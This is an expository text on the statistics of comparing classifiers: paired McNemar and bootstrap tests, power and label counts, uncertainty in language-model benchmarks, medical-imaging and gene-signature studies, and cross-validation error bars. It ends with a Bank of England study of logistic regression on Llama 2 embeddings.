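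Different versions of the test can give different results when there are few discordant examples. The exact version adds up coin-toss probabilities instead of using the bell curve, and gives 0.27 for the charity. The mid-p version does the same but counts only half the probability of the observed split, which gives 0.21. An older correction to the bell-curve version, found in influential textbooks, also gives 0.27.

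The traditional advice is to use the exact version for small samples. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, tested this by calculating how often each version finds a difference when there is none, across 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. A test at the 5% level should do this no more than 5% of the time. The exact version averaged 2% and never went above 3.7%, so it misses real differences more often than necessary. The plain bell-curve version exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but its highest rate was 5.4%. The mid-p version never exceeded 5% and was almost as good as the bell-curve version at finding real differences.

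The choice of test can decide whether a result counts as significant. In one of Fagerland and colleagues' examples, 161 cancer patients received further treatment after a stem cell transplant. Sixteen patients gained a complete response and six lost one. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.053, and the mid-p test gives 0.035. Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever using the exact or corrected versions. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of methods for assessing clinical AI, says that researchers often prefer mid-p for small and moderate samples.

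A p-value of 0.21 is not evidence that the programs are equally accurate. The interval reaches 10 points in the language model's favour, and a true lead of 8 points fits the data about as well as no lead. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, warns against treating a non-significant result as support for "no difference". If the two programs cost the same to run, the charity should still pick the language model, because the best estimate is that it leads by 4 points. The uncertainty matters when the language model costs more, or when the messages can't leave the charity's own computers.

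### Resampling pairs

The percentile bootstrap redraws the test set many times with replacement. To compare two classifiers, it keeps both classifiers' results for each message drawn and records the difference between their accuracies in each resample. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of those differences.

The charity's interval is −2 to 10 points, close to the formula's −2.2 to 10.2. Either end can move by half a point from run to run, since the difference in each resample is a whole number of messages out of 200. The small classifier scores higher in about 9% of the resamples, and the two tie in another 3%.

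Resampling each program's results separately would break the pairing. A resample might then give the language model many easy messages and the small classifier many hard ones, which can't happen when both programs classify the same messages. The interval would widen to about the width of the unpaired one.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages like accuracy, but it also works for a difference in F1, where the paired formula doesn't apply. The steps don't change, except that the computer calculates two F1 scores for each resample.

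Very small samples cause the same problem here as they do for a single classifier. Suppose the charity had tested both programs on only 20 messages, and the language model alone was right on four of them and the small classifier alone on none. No resample can put the small classifier ahead. The bootstrap interval is 5 to 40 points and the formula's interval is 2.5 to 37.5, so both exclude zero. But if the two programs were equally accurate, all four disagreements would favour the same program one time in eight, and the mid-p test gives a p-value of 0.06.

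### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

Companies that ask the US Food and Drug Administration to approve AI medical devices must report confidence intervals with their performance figures, as André and colleagues note. People often compare classifiers by their separate intervals, but two classifiers can differ even if their intervals overlap.

The charity's intervals are 76.7% to 87.3% for the language model and 72.3% to 83.7% for the small classifier. They overlap, and the paired test also shows no clear difference. If the 40 discordant messages had split 30 to 10, the language model would still score 82%, and the small classifier would score 72%, with an interval of 65.8% to 78.2%. The two intervals would still overlap, but the paired difference would be 10 points, give or take 6, and McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.002.

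The overlap rule fails because it adds the two margins together. The charity's original intervals would stop overlapping only if the gap were larger than 5.3 plus 5.7, or about 11 points. That threshold would be right if one program's score were always too low when the other's was too high. With separate test sets, the variances add, and the threshold is 7.8 points. Pairing lowers it to 6.2 points.

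*Contrasting Diversity Values*, a study of how ecologists compare measurements, simulated 10,000 comparisons to see how strict the rule is. In a typical set of simulations, 95% intervals overlapped 99.5% of the time, so the rule found a difference only 0.5% of the time, where a proper test would find one 5% of the time. Intervals at the 84% level came closest to an ordinary 5% test. That level works for independent samples with similar standard errors, but for paired results the right level depends on the correlation. For the charity's two programs it would be about 73%.

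Another shortcut is to check whether one classifier's score lies outside the other's interval. With separate test sets, this errs in the opposite direction because it ignores the uncertainty in the second score. According to the guide to misreadings, if two independent studies measure the same quantity equally precisely, the first study's 95% interval contains the second study's estimate only 83% of the time. The shortcut would therefore show a difference between two identical classifiers 17% of the time. In 1996, Martin and Hirschberg warned machine-learning researchers about a common significance test that used too small a standard deviation and found too many differences.

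With paired results, even this lenient shortcut can miss a clear difference. Suppose the language model alone was right on 12 messages, the small classifier alone was right on two, and their scores were 82% and 77%. Each score lies just inside the other program's interval, but McNemar's test gives a p-value under 0.01. The programs agree on 93% of the messages, and the language model is right on 12 of the other 14. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, still lists "overlap means no significant difference" as a false reading.

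### How many labels a gap requires

Power is the probability that a test finds a difference of a given size when the difference is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. To get there, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. The first 1.96 are needed for the result to be significant, and another 0.84 ensure that 80% of samples land beyond that point. Leaving out the small $\delta^2$ term in the standard error gives

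$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,d}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{7.85\,d}{\delta^2}.$$

If the programs disagree on 20% of messages and the true gap is 4 points, the charity needs 7.85 × 0.20 / 0.0016, or about 980 labels. The table shows the number of labels needed for other gaps and disagreement rates, rounded to the nearest ten.

| True gap | 10% discordant | 20% discordant | 30% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
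| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,920 | 5,890 |
| 4 points | 490 | 980 | 1,470 |
| 8 points | 120 | 250 | 370 |
| 12 points | impossible | 110 | 160 |

Halving the accuracy gap between two classifiers quadruples the number of labels needed to detect it. The number also rises in proportion to the share of discordant examples, which only one of the two classifiers gets right. For a given gap, two classifiers that make similar mistakes are therefore easier to tell apart than two that make unrelated ones. One cell in the table is impossible because a 12-point gap requires at least 12% of the examples to be discordant.

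With its 200 labels, the charity has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 9 points. If the true gap is 4 points, its chance is only about one in four. The observed gap has to be around 6 or 7 points to be significant, so any significant result would overstate a true gap of 4.

Card and colleagues work through a similar case, in which a new model is 2 points more accurate than an old one, the two agree on 90% of examples, and the test set has 500 examples. They simulated many test sets and ran McNemar's test on each. The estimated power was about 25%, and the significant results overstated the true gap by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 examples, the power rose to nearly 80% and the factor fell to 1.1.

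The hard part of planning is guessing how often two classifiers will disagree before anyone has labelled the test messages. If the charity has labelled messages left over from development, it can estimate this by running both classifiers on them. Card and colleagues found that, on a reading-comprehension benchmark, agreement between models on the development data predicted agreement on the test data with a correlation of 0.99.

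They also fitted a formula to ten strong models on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. It predicts agreement as 0.41, plus 0.58 times the weaker model's accuracy, minus 0.47 times the gap between the two accuracies. For accuracies of 78% and 82%, that gives 84%, not far from the charity's 80%. But all of those models were neural networks trained in similar ways. A language model following written instructions and a small classifier trained on a few hundred messages probably share fewer mistakes, so relying on the formula may underestimate the number of labels needed.

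The same method showed that several test sets for the GLUE tasks, as they stood in 2020, were too small for the improvements being reported. One had 147 examples and needed a gap of 5.3 points for 80% power, but the average claimed improvement was 1.7 points. Another had 1,725 examples and needed a gap of 1.6 points, but the average claimed improvement was 0.6 points. Most of the papers hadn't run a significance test on the test set. Card and colleagues estimated that about half of the reported improvements would have been statistically significant.

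Even studies with 80% power can easily appear to contradict each other. If two teams each run such a study of the same real difference, both find it only 64% of the time. In 32% of cases, according to the guide to misreadings, only one team finds it. Two charities with 980 labels each could therefore publish seemingly opposite conclusions about the same two programs without either making a mistake.

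### Language-model evaluations

Miller applied these methods to tests of language models, where companies usually put the highest score in bold and leave out the uncertainty. An invented example compares two models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on 5,000 mathematics problems, while Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on 164 coding problems and by 2.7 points on 2,500 school-level mathematics questions.

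The paired intervals favour the opposite conclusion. Only the mathematics interval excludes zero, with Galleon ahead by 1.2 to 3.8 points. The coding interval is wide, from −7.2 to 1.0, because there are only 164 problems. The interval for the school-level questions is also wide, from −6.1 to 0.7, even though there are 2,500 of them, because they are 250 problems translated into several languages and the standard error has to account for that grouping.

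Miller's sample-size formula is the one above with the variance split into two parts:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance of the difference between the models' average scores on each question, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure the randomness in each model's answers, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the number of times each model answers each question. In Miller's worked example, which has no randomness in the answers and a correlation of 0.5 between the models, 969 questions are needed to detect a 3-point gap. Miller concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions.

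Miller's example reduces the variance of the difference by a third, but pairing halves it when two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, so the corrected number is about 730 questions. The advice still holds for right-or-wrong scores, which vary more than the smooth scores in the example. If exactly one model is right on 20% of the questions, detecting a 3-point gap requires about 1,740 questions.

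Repeating the questions reduces uncertainty more in a comparison than in a single score. Pairing cancels the variation in question difficulty that the two models share, but not the randomness in their separate answers, so randomness makes up a larger share of the remaining uncertainty. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions and very random answers, asking each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable gap from about 13 points to about 7. The charity would gain much less, because the small classifier gives the same answer every time and a language model labelling short messages usually varies less than the models in that example.

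Miller relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent observations roughly follow a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues argue that language-model tests often have too few questions for this approximation to hold. They also simulated small tests on pairs of models whose results were usually positively correlated. On the smallest tests, the paired bell-curve and bootstrap intervals both contained the true difference between the models much less often than they should have.

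They recommend a Bayesian method, which starts from a range of possible true values and weights them by how well they fit the data. The computer draws 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation. For each combination, it calculates the likelihood of the four observed counts (both right, only the first right, only the second right, both wrong). It then redraws the combinations in proportion to those likelihoods and takes an interval from the percentiles of the difference in accuracy. In their simulations, this interval had close to the right coverage even for small tests. Its advantage over the paired bell-curve interval was largest when the models differed a lot, and the two methods did about equally well when the models were equally accurate.

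Bowyer and colleagues deliberately don't name a number of questions above which the bell curve is safe, because it depends on the case. With the charity's 40 discordant examples, the choice of method hardly matters. A simpler Bayesian calculation, which starts by treating every possible division of messages among the four outcomes as equally likely, gives an interval of about −2.3 to 10.1 points. The formula gave −2.2 to 10.2, so the number of labels limits the charity more than the choice of method does.

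### Claims of superiority in medical imaging

Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) reviewed 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image analysis, in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*. Of these, 126 were about classification and 221 about segmentation, which means outlining organs or tumours in an image. More than 80% of the 347 papers claimed that their method beat earlier ones, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested whether the difference was statistically significant.

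For 43 of the classification papers, it was possible to calculate the probability of a false claim, which is the probability that the second-ranked method was really at least as good as the first. It can't exceed 50%, because the first-ranked method scored higher. The calculation starts from the discordant counts, where $x_1$ is the number of examples that only the first method got right and $x_2$ is the number that only the second got right. It treats all possible true proportions as equally likely beforehand, simulates many that fit the counts, and records how often the second method's true accuracy is at least as high as the first's.

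For the charity's split of 24 to 16, this gives a 10.6% probability that the small classifier is at least as accurate as the language model. This probability is always exactly half the mid-p value from McNemar's test, so a 5% probability of a false claim corresponds to a mid-p value of 0.10, a more lenient standard than the usual 0.05.

In 86% of the classification papers the probability of a false claim was above 5%, and in 58% it was above 30%. Most papers therefore reported too little evidence to rule out that the ranking was due to chance, though this doesn't mean that 86% of the claims were false. The median gap between the top two methods was 1 percentage point, and the median test set had 500 images. The corresponding figures for segmentation papers were lower, at 53% and 25%, although the median test set had only 62 images. Each image in a segmentation test provides a detailed score,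 while in classification it is only right or wrong.

The weak point is that the papers didn't report discordant counts, so Christodoulou and colleagues had to assume how often both methods were right on the same image. They ran five kinds of neural network on 12 medical tasks and found a median of 67%, with the middle half of the results between 47% and 83%. They applied the median to every paper. When that was arithmetically impossible for a paper's accuracies, they used the nearest possible value.

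This adjustment can have a large effect. Suppose two methods score 90% and 89% on 500 images. They must both be right on at least 79% of the images, so the adjustment raises the assumed 67% to 79%. The probability of a false claim is then 31%. But at exactly 79%, the two methods never fail on the same image, which is unrealistic when some images are hard to read. If both methods are right on 83% of the images, the probability is 27%, and if both are right on 87%, it is 16%. For two methods that score below 67%, the adjustment instead assumes as few disagreements as possible, which makes a claim look safer than it probably is.

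So the finding that most papers fall short of the 5% standard is more secure than the one that more than half exceed 30%. Christodoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis with 47% and 83% in place of 67% and reached the same overall conclusion. Their calculation also leaves out some problems that would make matters worse, such as researchers trying many versions of a method on one test set and reporting the best.

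They estimate that supporting a 1-point improvement in accuracy would take a test set at least eight times the median size, or 4,000 images. That many images would make an observed 1-point gap fairly convincing. A team that wants an 80% chance of detecting a true 1-point gap needs more, because the observed gap will often be smaller than the true one. If the two methods disagree on 15% of the images, the formula gives nearly 12,000.

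## Medical classifiers trained and tested on the same patients

A hospital that wants to predict which tumours will return after surgery may have records for only 100 patients, and collecting 100 more could take years. Those patients have to supply both the training and test examples. Each patient moved from training to testing makes the accuracy estimate a little more certain but the classifier a little weaker. Researchers in cancer genetics and brain imaging faced this trade-off early, and when they resampled their data, they found far more uncertainty than the published accuracies suggested.

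### Seven cancer studies and 500 random splits

Around 2000, biologists began to use microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample at once. Researchers typically compared tumours that had spread with tumours that hadn't, picked the genes whose activity differed most, and built a classifier from that list, which was called a gene signature. The samples were small. *On the Epistemological Crisis in Genomics* (Dougherty, 2008) lists seven cancer classifiers built from 20 to 50 patients each. With so many genes and so few patients, some genes will correlate with the outcome by chance.

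Most researchers divided their patients into a training set and a test set once. In *The Lancet* in 2005, Michiels, Koscielny and Hill returned to seven of the largest studies of cancer prognosis and divided the patients many times at random. Van Vliet, Reyal and colleagues, in *Outcome prediction in breast cancer*, a set of lecture slides, list what the seven classifiers predicted. Two were for lung cancer, and the others were for lymphoma, leukaemia, breast cancer, liver cancer and medulloblastoma, a brain tumour. Svensson, Stalpers and colleagues (2006), in *Analysis of Gene Expression Using Gene Sets Discriminates Cancer Patients*, borrowed the method and spelled out its steps:

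1. Fix a training-set size and draw that many patients at random, half with each outcome.
2. Find the 50 genes whose activity correlates most strongly with the outcome in those patients.
3. Average the activity of those genes within each outcome group, which gives two profiles.
4. Assign each remaining patient to the closer profile, and record the share of wrong answers.
5. Do this 500 times, then start again with a different training-set size.

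In five of the seven cancer studies, the classifiers did no better than a coin flip. Ioannidis (2005), in *Microarrays and molecular research*, a comment in the same issue, wrote that the other two "barely beat horoscopes". Other researchers disputed this. They applied cross-validation, which the next sections explain, to the same seven datasets, and only one gave an uninformative classifier. With samples this small, whether the data seem to contain any signal can depend on the choice of analysis.

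The gene lists were less stable than the error rates. The best-known breast cancer signature had 70 genes and came from 78 patients, with another 19 for testing. *Interpretation of microarray data in cancer* (Michiels, Koscielny and Hill, 2007) describes drawing 78 of those 97 patients at random 500 times and picking the top 50 genes each time. At least one list included 564 different genes, but only 14 of the published 70 appeared in more than half of the lists. Many genes correlate with the outcome about equally well, so swapping a few patients can change the ranking. Different lists can also predict about equally well, so the classifiers can still be useful. Van Vliet and colleagues found that signatures from two separate breast cancer datasets overlapped by only about 1% on average. When they pooled three datasets for each signature, the overlap rose to 13%.

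Researchers later tested the 70-gene signature on 180 patients from outside the original study. It flagged 93% of those whose cancer spread within five years, but also almost half of those whose cancer didn't. In a separate group of 307 patients, the figures were similar, at 90% and 58%. Michiels and colleagues consider testing on new patients the only proper way to evaluate the finished rule, since each random split of the original patients produces a slightly different rule.

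Repeating the split 500 times can also produce error bars that are much too small. Svensson and colleagues used data from 38 prostate cancer patients to predict who would suffer severe side effects from radiotherapy. Their better classifier was right 86% of the time, give or take 2 points. A margin that small would normally require about 1,200 independent patients. With 38, the margin would be about 11 points, even if the classifier had been trained beforehand on other patients. The classifier was right for eight of 12 new patients, which gives a Wilson interval of 39% to 86%.

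### Why the range can widen as the training set grows

Suppose a team has 200 labelled patients and a classifier that is right about 80% of the time. Training on 50 patients leaves 150 for testing, while training on 180 leaves only 20. The binomial formula gives the margins in the third column of the table.

| Training patients | Test patients | 95% margin, separate samples | 95% margin, random splits of the same 200 |
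|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 6.4 points | 3.2 points |
| 150 | 50 | 11.1 points | 9.6 points |
| 180 | 20 | 17.5 points | 16.7 points |

The last column shows the spread the team would see if it repeatedly split its own 200 patients and the classifier hardly changed between splits. Test sets of 150 overlap heavily, which keeps their scores close together, while test sets of 20 hardly overlap. As the test set shrinks from 150 to 20, the percentile range over many splits therefore widens faster than the formula suggests, from about 3 points either side to about 17.

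As the training set grows, a classifier's average accuracy usually rises, but the range around it widens because the test sets shrink. The wider range does not mean that more training data makes the classifier erratic. With a large separate test set of constant size, the range would normally narrow, because classifiers trained on more examples tend to resemble each other more.

The widening also affects any comparison with chance. Suppose a classifier is wrong for 35% of patients, which is better than guessing. On test sets of 20, its measured error rate will range from 15% to 55%. Because that range includes 50%, a reader will conclude that the classifier may be no better than guessing. With 150 test patients, the range would be about 27% to 43%. So a weak classifier can appear to fail at large training sizes because too few patients are left to test it.

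### How many patients to train on

Dobbin and Simon (2011), in *Optimally splitting cases for training and testing high dimensional classifiers*, treat the split as an optimisation problem. They assume that the hospital will eventually use a classifier trained on all its patients, and that the purpose of the split is to estimate how accurate that classifier will be. The expected squared error of the estimate has three parts:

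$$\text{MSE}\;\propto\;A+V+B.$$

$A$ is the variation in true accuracy between classifiers trained on different samples of the same size. $V$ is the binomial noise from the test set. $B$ is the squared shortfall in accuracy from training on fewer patients than the final classifier will use.

Suppose the classifier would reach 80% accuracy if trained on all 200 patients, 79% on 150, 77% on 100 and 72% on 50. Training on 50 leaves 150 patients for a precise test, but the score is 8 points too low on average, and the typical total error is 8.8 points. Training on 100 gives a shortfall of 3 points and a standard error of 4.2, for a total error of 5.2. Training on 150 gives a total error of 5.8. Training on 180 almost removes the shortfall, but testing on only 20 patients leaves an error of about 9 points. These figures leave out $A$, which Dobbin and Simon found to be relatively small in most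 of their simulations.

The best split between training and test patients depends on how hard the problem is. In one simulation with 200 patients and a weak but learnable signal, the best choice was to train on 170. When even the full dataset gave a classifier barely better than guessing, it was to train on 10 and test on 190, because more training patients didn't help. The best split also varied across real datasets. For 240 lymphoma patients it was 150 for training and 90 for testing. For 131 brain tumour patients it was 40 and 91, because accuracy stopped improving after about 40 training patients. The usual rule of training on two thirds was close to the best with at least 100 patients and an accuracy of 85% or more, and it usually added little error even when another split was better. It did worst on the brain tumour data, where it added about 2 points of error.

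### Cross-validation, step by step

A single split uses each patient once, either for training or for testing. Cross-validation uses everyone for both, though never for both at once. With 200 patients and five parts, which researchers call folds, it works like this:

1. Shuffle the patients and divide them into five folds of 40.
2. Set the first fold aside and train a classifier on the other 160 patients.
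3. Score that classifier on the 40 patients it has never seen.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other four folds, training a new classifier each time.
5. Divide the total number of right answers by 200.

Say the five classifiers get 34, 31, 32, 29 and 34 patients right out of 40 each. That makes 160 of 200, a cross-validated accuracy of 80%. The team then usually trains a sixth classifier on all 200 patients and puts that one into use. The number of folds, $k$, can range from two to the number of patients. With one fold per patient, which is called leave-one-out, each classifier trains on everyone except one patient.

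Every training step has to start from scratch in each fold. Simon (2006) warned that biomedical researchers, statisticians and computer scientists often overlooked this. If the best genes are chosen once, using all the patients, and only the later steps are cross-validated, the test patients have already influenced which genes the classifier uses. Van Vliet and colleagues list published error rates affected by this mistake. In one case, with 78 breast tumours, the reported error was 1%, while the error with proper selection was around 35%. The mistake biases the score itself, so a correct error bar around it wouldn't help.

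### The spread across folds

The five fold scores in the example are 85%, 77.5%, 80%, 72.5% and 85%. They are not independent, so the usual formula for the standard error, which divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of measurements, is not valid here. It would divide 5.3 points by the square root of five and give 2.4 points.

Any two of the five classifiers share 120 of their 160 training patients. The folds also train on each other's test patients. If the first fold happens to contain several unusual cases, they lower its own score, and they also go into the training of the other four classifiers. If every pair of fold scores has variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

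$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2.$$

The ordinary standard error includes only the first term. Adding folds or repeated splits shrinks that term but not the second, because the number of patients stays the same.

Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured how far off cross-validated accuracy can be in brain imaging, where researchers train classifiers to tell from a scan what a person is looking at or whether they have a disease. The median sample size across 642 such studies was 89. Varoquaux simulated scans from two groups and trained a linear support vector machine, which separates groups with a flat boundary, to tell them apart. The groups differed enough for it to be right about 75% of the time. Each run cross-validated the classifier on 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 samples and compared the result with its accuracy on 10,000 new ones. After 1,000 runs, Varoquaux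 took the 5th and 95th percentiles of the differences.

| Samples | Leave-one-out: margin from the fold spread | Leave-one-out: actual margin | 50 random splits: margin from the spread | 50 random splits: actual margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 13.8 points | 18.9 points | 3.4 points | 15.3 points |
| 100 | 7.4 points | 10.3 points | 2.0 points | 8.1 points |
| 300 | 4.1 points | 5.9 points | 1.1 points | 4.1 points |
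| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 2.9 points | 0.6 points | 2.1 points |

These margins cover 90% of runs, so a 95% margin would be about a fifth wider. With 100 samples, a classifier with a cross-validated accuracy of 75% could easily have a true accuracy of 65% or 85%. Error bars based on the spread across folds were 73% of the right width for leave-one-out and 26% for 50 random splits that each held out a fifth of the data, even though the random splits gave a more accurate estimate.

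The correlation formula explains why repeated splits do so badly. Two random test sets of 20 from the same 100 samples share four samples on average, which by itself gives their scores a correlation of about 0.2. With 50 splits, a correlation of 0.28 makes the naive error bar a quarter of its proper width. Running 500 splits would make the naive bar roughly three times narrower still, but the estimate would be hardly any more accurate.

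Most of the actual error comes from having few test samples, not from unstable training. Varoquaux repeated the simulation with a classifier that was given the process used to generate the artificial data and so needed no training, and the errors were very similar. The binomial formula supports this. For a true accuracy of 75%, it gives 90% margins of 7.1 points for 100 samples and 4.1 for 300, close to the actual margins for repeated splits. Leave-one-out had noticeably larger errors than the formula predicts. When no better tool is available, the binomial margin for the total number of patients is a reasonable lower limit on the uncertainty of cross-validated results, and is far more realistic than the spread between splits.

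Real brain scans gave errors at least as large. In an earlier experiment, Varoquaux and colleagues cross-validated classifiers on half of each dataset and then measured their accuracy on the other half. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the difference between the two accuracies were at least 10 points from zero. A public competition to diagnose schizophrenia from scans scored the same entries on two test sets, one of 30 people and one of 28, and the scores differed by up to about 15 points either way. Varoquaux halves this difference to estimate the error in a single score. If the two errors are independent and of similar size, it should instead be divided by the square root of two, which gives about 11 points.

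### Many analyses on few patients

Wide error bars are a bigger problem when researchers can try several methods and report only the best. Varoquaux took scans of a person looking at faces and places and swapped the labels in every other session, so no classifier should have done better than 50%. Almost 50 standard variations of the analysis scored between 44% and 52% on all 12 sessions. On subsets of six sessions some reached 57%, and on subsets of four some reached 71%. A researcher who had only four sessions and published only the best variation could have reported accuracy well above chance, despite the swapped labels.

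In the reviews Varoquaux combined, studies with small samples generally reported higher accuracies than studies with large ones. This may be partly because small studies with unlucky scores were never published. Larger studies also tend to include more varied patients, which makes prediction harder, so luck and selective publication may not explain the whole gap.

Dougherty concludes that cross-validation with thousands of genes and fewer than 100 patients doesn't give an acceptable estimate of error. Dougherty therefore holds that the vast majority of papers on microarray classifiers haven't been shown to have scientific content, and that many have been shown to lack it. Varoquaux concludes from similar numbers that cross-validation is still the best available tool, because it tests a classifier on data it hasn't seen and makes few assumptions, but that a new method needs testing on several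 datasets before anyone believes it is better than an old one. Varoquaux's view seems right for the charity's kind of problem, where a margin of error of several points is uncomfortable but still rules out many possible accuracies. Dougherty's view is more convincing when the claimed accuracy is only slightly above chance.

### Why no formula fixes the error bar

The scores are correlated, but estimating the correlation and putting it into the formula cannot give an unbiased estimate of the variance, meaning one that is right on average over repeated studies. *No unbiased estimator of the variance of k-fold cross-validation*, a 2004 paper by Bengio and Grandvalet that Varoquaux cites, gives a short proof that no such estimator exists.

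Score each of $n$ patients 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and let $\mu$ be the average error rate. Each score has variance $\sigma^2$. Two patients in the same fold have covariance $\omega$, because the same classifier judged them, and two patients in different folds have covariance $\gamma$, because their classifiers share training data. With $m$ patients in each fold, the variance of the cross-validated error rate is

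$$\frac{1}{n}\sigma^2+\frac{m-1}{n}\,\omega+\frac{n-m}{n}\,\gamma.$$

The variance is a weighted sum of $\sigma^2$, $\omega$ and $\gamma$. From one round of cross-validation, a researcher can average the squared scores, the products of scores within a fold, and the products of scores from different folds. The expected values of these averages are $\sigma^2+\mu^2$, $\omega+\mu^2$ and $\gamma+\mu^2$. To cancel the unknown $\mu^2$, the researcher has to combine the averages with weights that add up to 0. The weights in the variance add up to 1, so no combination of the averages gives an unbiased estimate of it.

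A researcher has only one sample of patients. If all the classifiers do well, the cause could be a good method or an easy sample, and one round of cross-validation cannot show which. Putting an error bar on the accuracy estimate therefore requires an added assumption, and treating the folds as independent amounts to assuming that $\gamma$ is zero.

### Nested cross-validation

In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) ask whose accuracy the procedure measures. Simon gave the usual answer in 2006, that it estimates the accuracy of the classifier built on the full dataset. Bates and colleagues proved that for ordinary linear regression it instead estimates the average error of models trained on other samples from the same population. They found the same pattern for most popular methods of estimating error, including a single split and the bootstrap. A cross-validated score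 of 80% therefore describes the training procedure better than it describes the particular classifier a hospital installs.

They also found that ordinary cross-validation intervals can have coverage far below the stated level, and they proposed nested cross-validation, which tests cross-validation on the data themselves. With five folds of 40 patients, the researcher sets one fold aside and estimates accuracy by running a complete cross-validation on the other 160 patients, training on 120 and testing on 40 each time. The researcher then trains on all 160 and scores the resulting model on the fold set aside.

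Suppose the inner estimate is 81% and the locked fold gives 72.5%. The gap is 8.5 points, and its square is about 72. Part of the gap is noise from testing on 40 patients, which has an expected square of about 50. Subtracting that leaves 22 as the squared error of cross-validation, and its square root is 4.7 points. The squared error from a single fold is very rough and can even come out negative, so the researcher averages it over all the folds and many reshuffles of the patients. The researcher then rescales the result, because the inner runs used fewer patients than the full dataset. *Confidence intervals for the Cox model test error from cross-validation* (2022) applies the procedure to models of patient survival, for which the ordinary intervals were again too short and contained the true value too rarely.

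Bates and colleagues report roughly correct coverage in many examples where the standard intervals failed. This doesn't contradict the 2004 proof, since the method depends on the rescaling being about right and isn't claimed to be exactly unbiased. The main drawback is computing time. One round with ten folds takes 100 model fits, and 100 reshuffles take 10,000. That is manageable for a simple model on 200 short texts but a serious obstacle for a neural network. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) tries to reduce the computing time for one family of simple models.

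Recent benchmarks of interval methods separate finished models from learning procedures. André and colleagues compare methods for a model that is already trained and will not change, for which the Wilson and percentile bootstrap intervals are suitable. They treat the variability of a whole learning procedure as a different subject, with its own studies, such as a 2024 benchmark by Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues. A team with enough patients for a separate test set should use the methods for finished models. A team that has to train and test on the same patients needs an interval for the procedure, and at a few hundred examples nested cross-validation is better supported than the spread between folds.

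A language model with a fixed prompt needs no training, so the charity can use all 200 labelled messages for testing. At 75% accuracy, the 90% margin of error is about 5 points. If the charity has no older messages and has to train its small classifier on the same 200, it must cross-validate. Scaling Varoquaux's results for 100 samples to 200 gives a margin of roughly 6 to 7 points, and the classifier may also be less accurate because it learns from so few examples.

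## A logistic regression against GPT-4: the Bank of England experiment

Buckmann and Hill (2025), in *Improving text classification*, compare a small classifier trained on up to a few hundred labels with a flagship language model on 17 labelled text datasets. Both work at the Bank of England, where staff might classify text to track the mood of company news or the tone of central bankers' speeches. The Bank published the work in May 2025 as a staff working paper, a format for research in progress that gives the researchers' views, not the Bank's.

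The most advanced model Buckmann and Hill tested was OpenAI's GPT-4, the usual standard for comparison when they did the work in late 2023. Their results therefore concern the leading model of three years ago.

### From a sentence to 4,096 numbers

The small-data method starts from Llama 2 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters that anyone can download. Buckmann and Hill used a compressed copy that stores each parameter in about four bits, so that it runs on an ordinary computer with 16 GB of memory and no graphics chip. They don't ask this model for an answer. They take the numbers it has computed just before it would give one, and train a much simpler classifier on those:

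1. Wrap the sentence in a question. A line from a company announcement gets the opening "The following sentence contains financial news", and after it comes a question asking whether the sentiment is (a) positive, (b) negative or (c) neutral.
2. Run the whole text through Llama 2 and stop before it produces its first word.
3. Copy out the 4,096 numbers in the model's final layer. This list is the sentence's embedding.
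4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the hand label from the 4,096 numbers.

Logistic regression gives each number a weight, adds up the weighted numbers and converts the total into a probability. With two classes, and with $\mathbf{e}$ for the embedding, $\mathbf{a}$ for the weights and $a_0$ for a constant, the probability of the first class is

$$p(\mathbf{e})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(a_0+\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{e})\right)}.$$

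With 100 labels and 4,096 weights, endless combinations of weights would fit the training examples perfectly. Buckmann and Hill therefore penalise large weights. Their computer looks for the weights that minimise

$$-\sum_k\Big[y_k\ln p(\mathbf{e}_k)+(1-y_k)\ln\big(1-p(\mathbf{e}_k)\big)\Big]+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert^2,$$

where $y_k$ is 1 if example $k$ belongs to the first class and 0 otherwise. (The paper prints the sum without its minus sign, which would reward wrong predictions.) The first part grows when the regression gives a low probability to the correct label, and the second grows with the size of the weights. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Researchers usually tune such a number on labelled data, but Buckmann and Hill always took the lightest of the 100 penalties that their software tries by default. Accuracy hardly depended on the choice, so a user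 doesn't have to spend labels on it.

The regression can do better than the language model whose embeddings it uses because it includes that model's answer as a special case. Llama 2 scores each possible next word by multiplying the embedding by a fixed list of weights for that word. If the weights for "Yes" are $\mathbf{e}_+$ and those for "No" are $\mathbf{e}_-$, the model scores "Yes" higher whenever $(\mathbf{e}_+-\mathbf{e}_-)\cdot\mathbf{e}$ is positive. A regression with $\mathbf{a}=\mathbf{e}_+-\mathbf{e}_-$ and $a_0=0$ gives the same answers. Training can then move the threshold, if the model says "Yes" too often, and can also use information in the embedding that doesn't affect the two words' scores.

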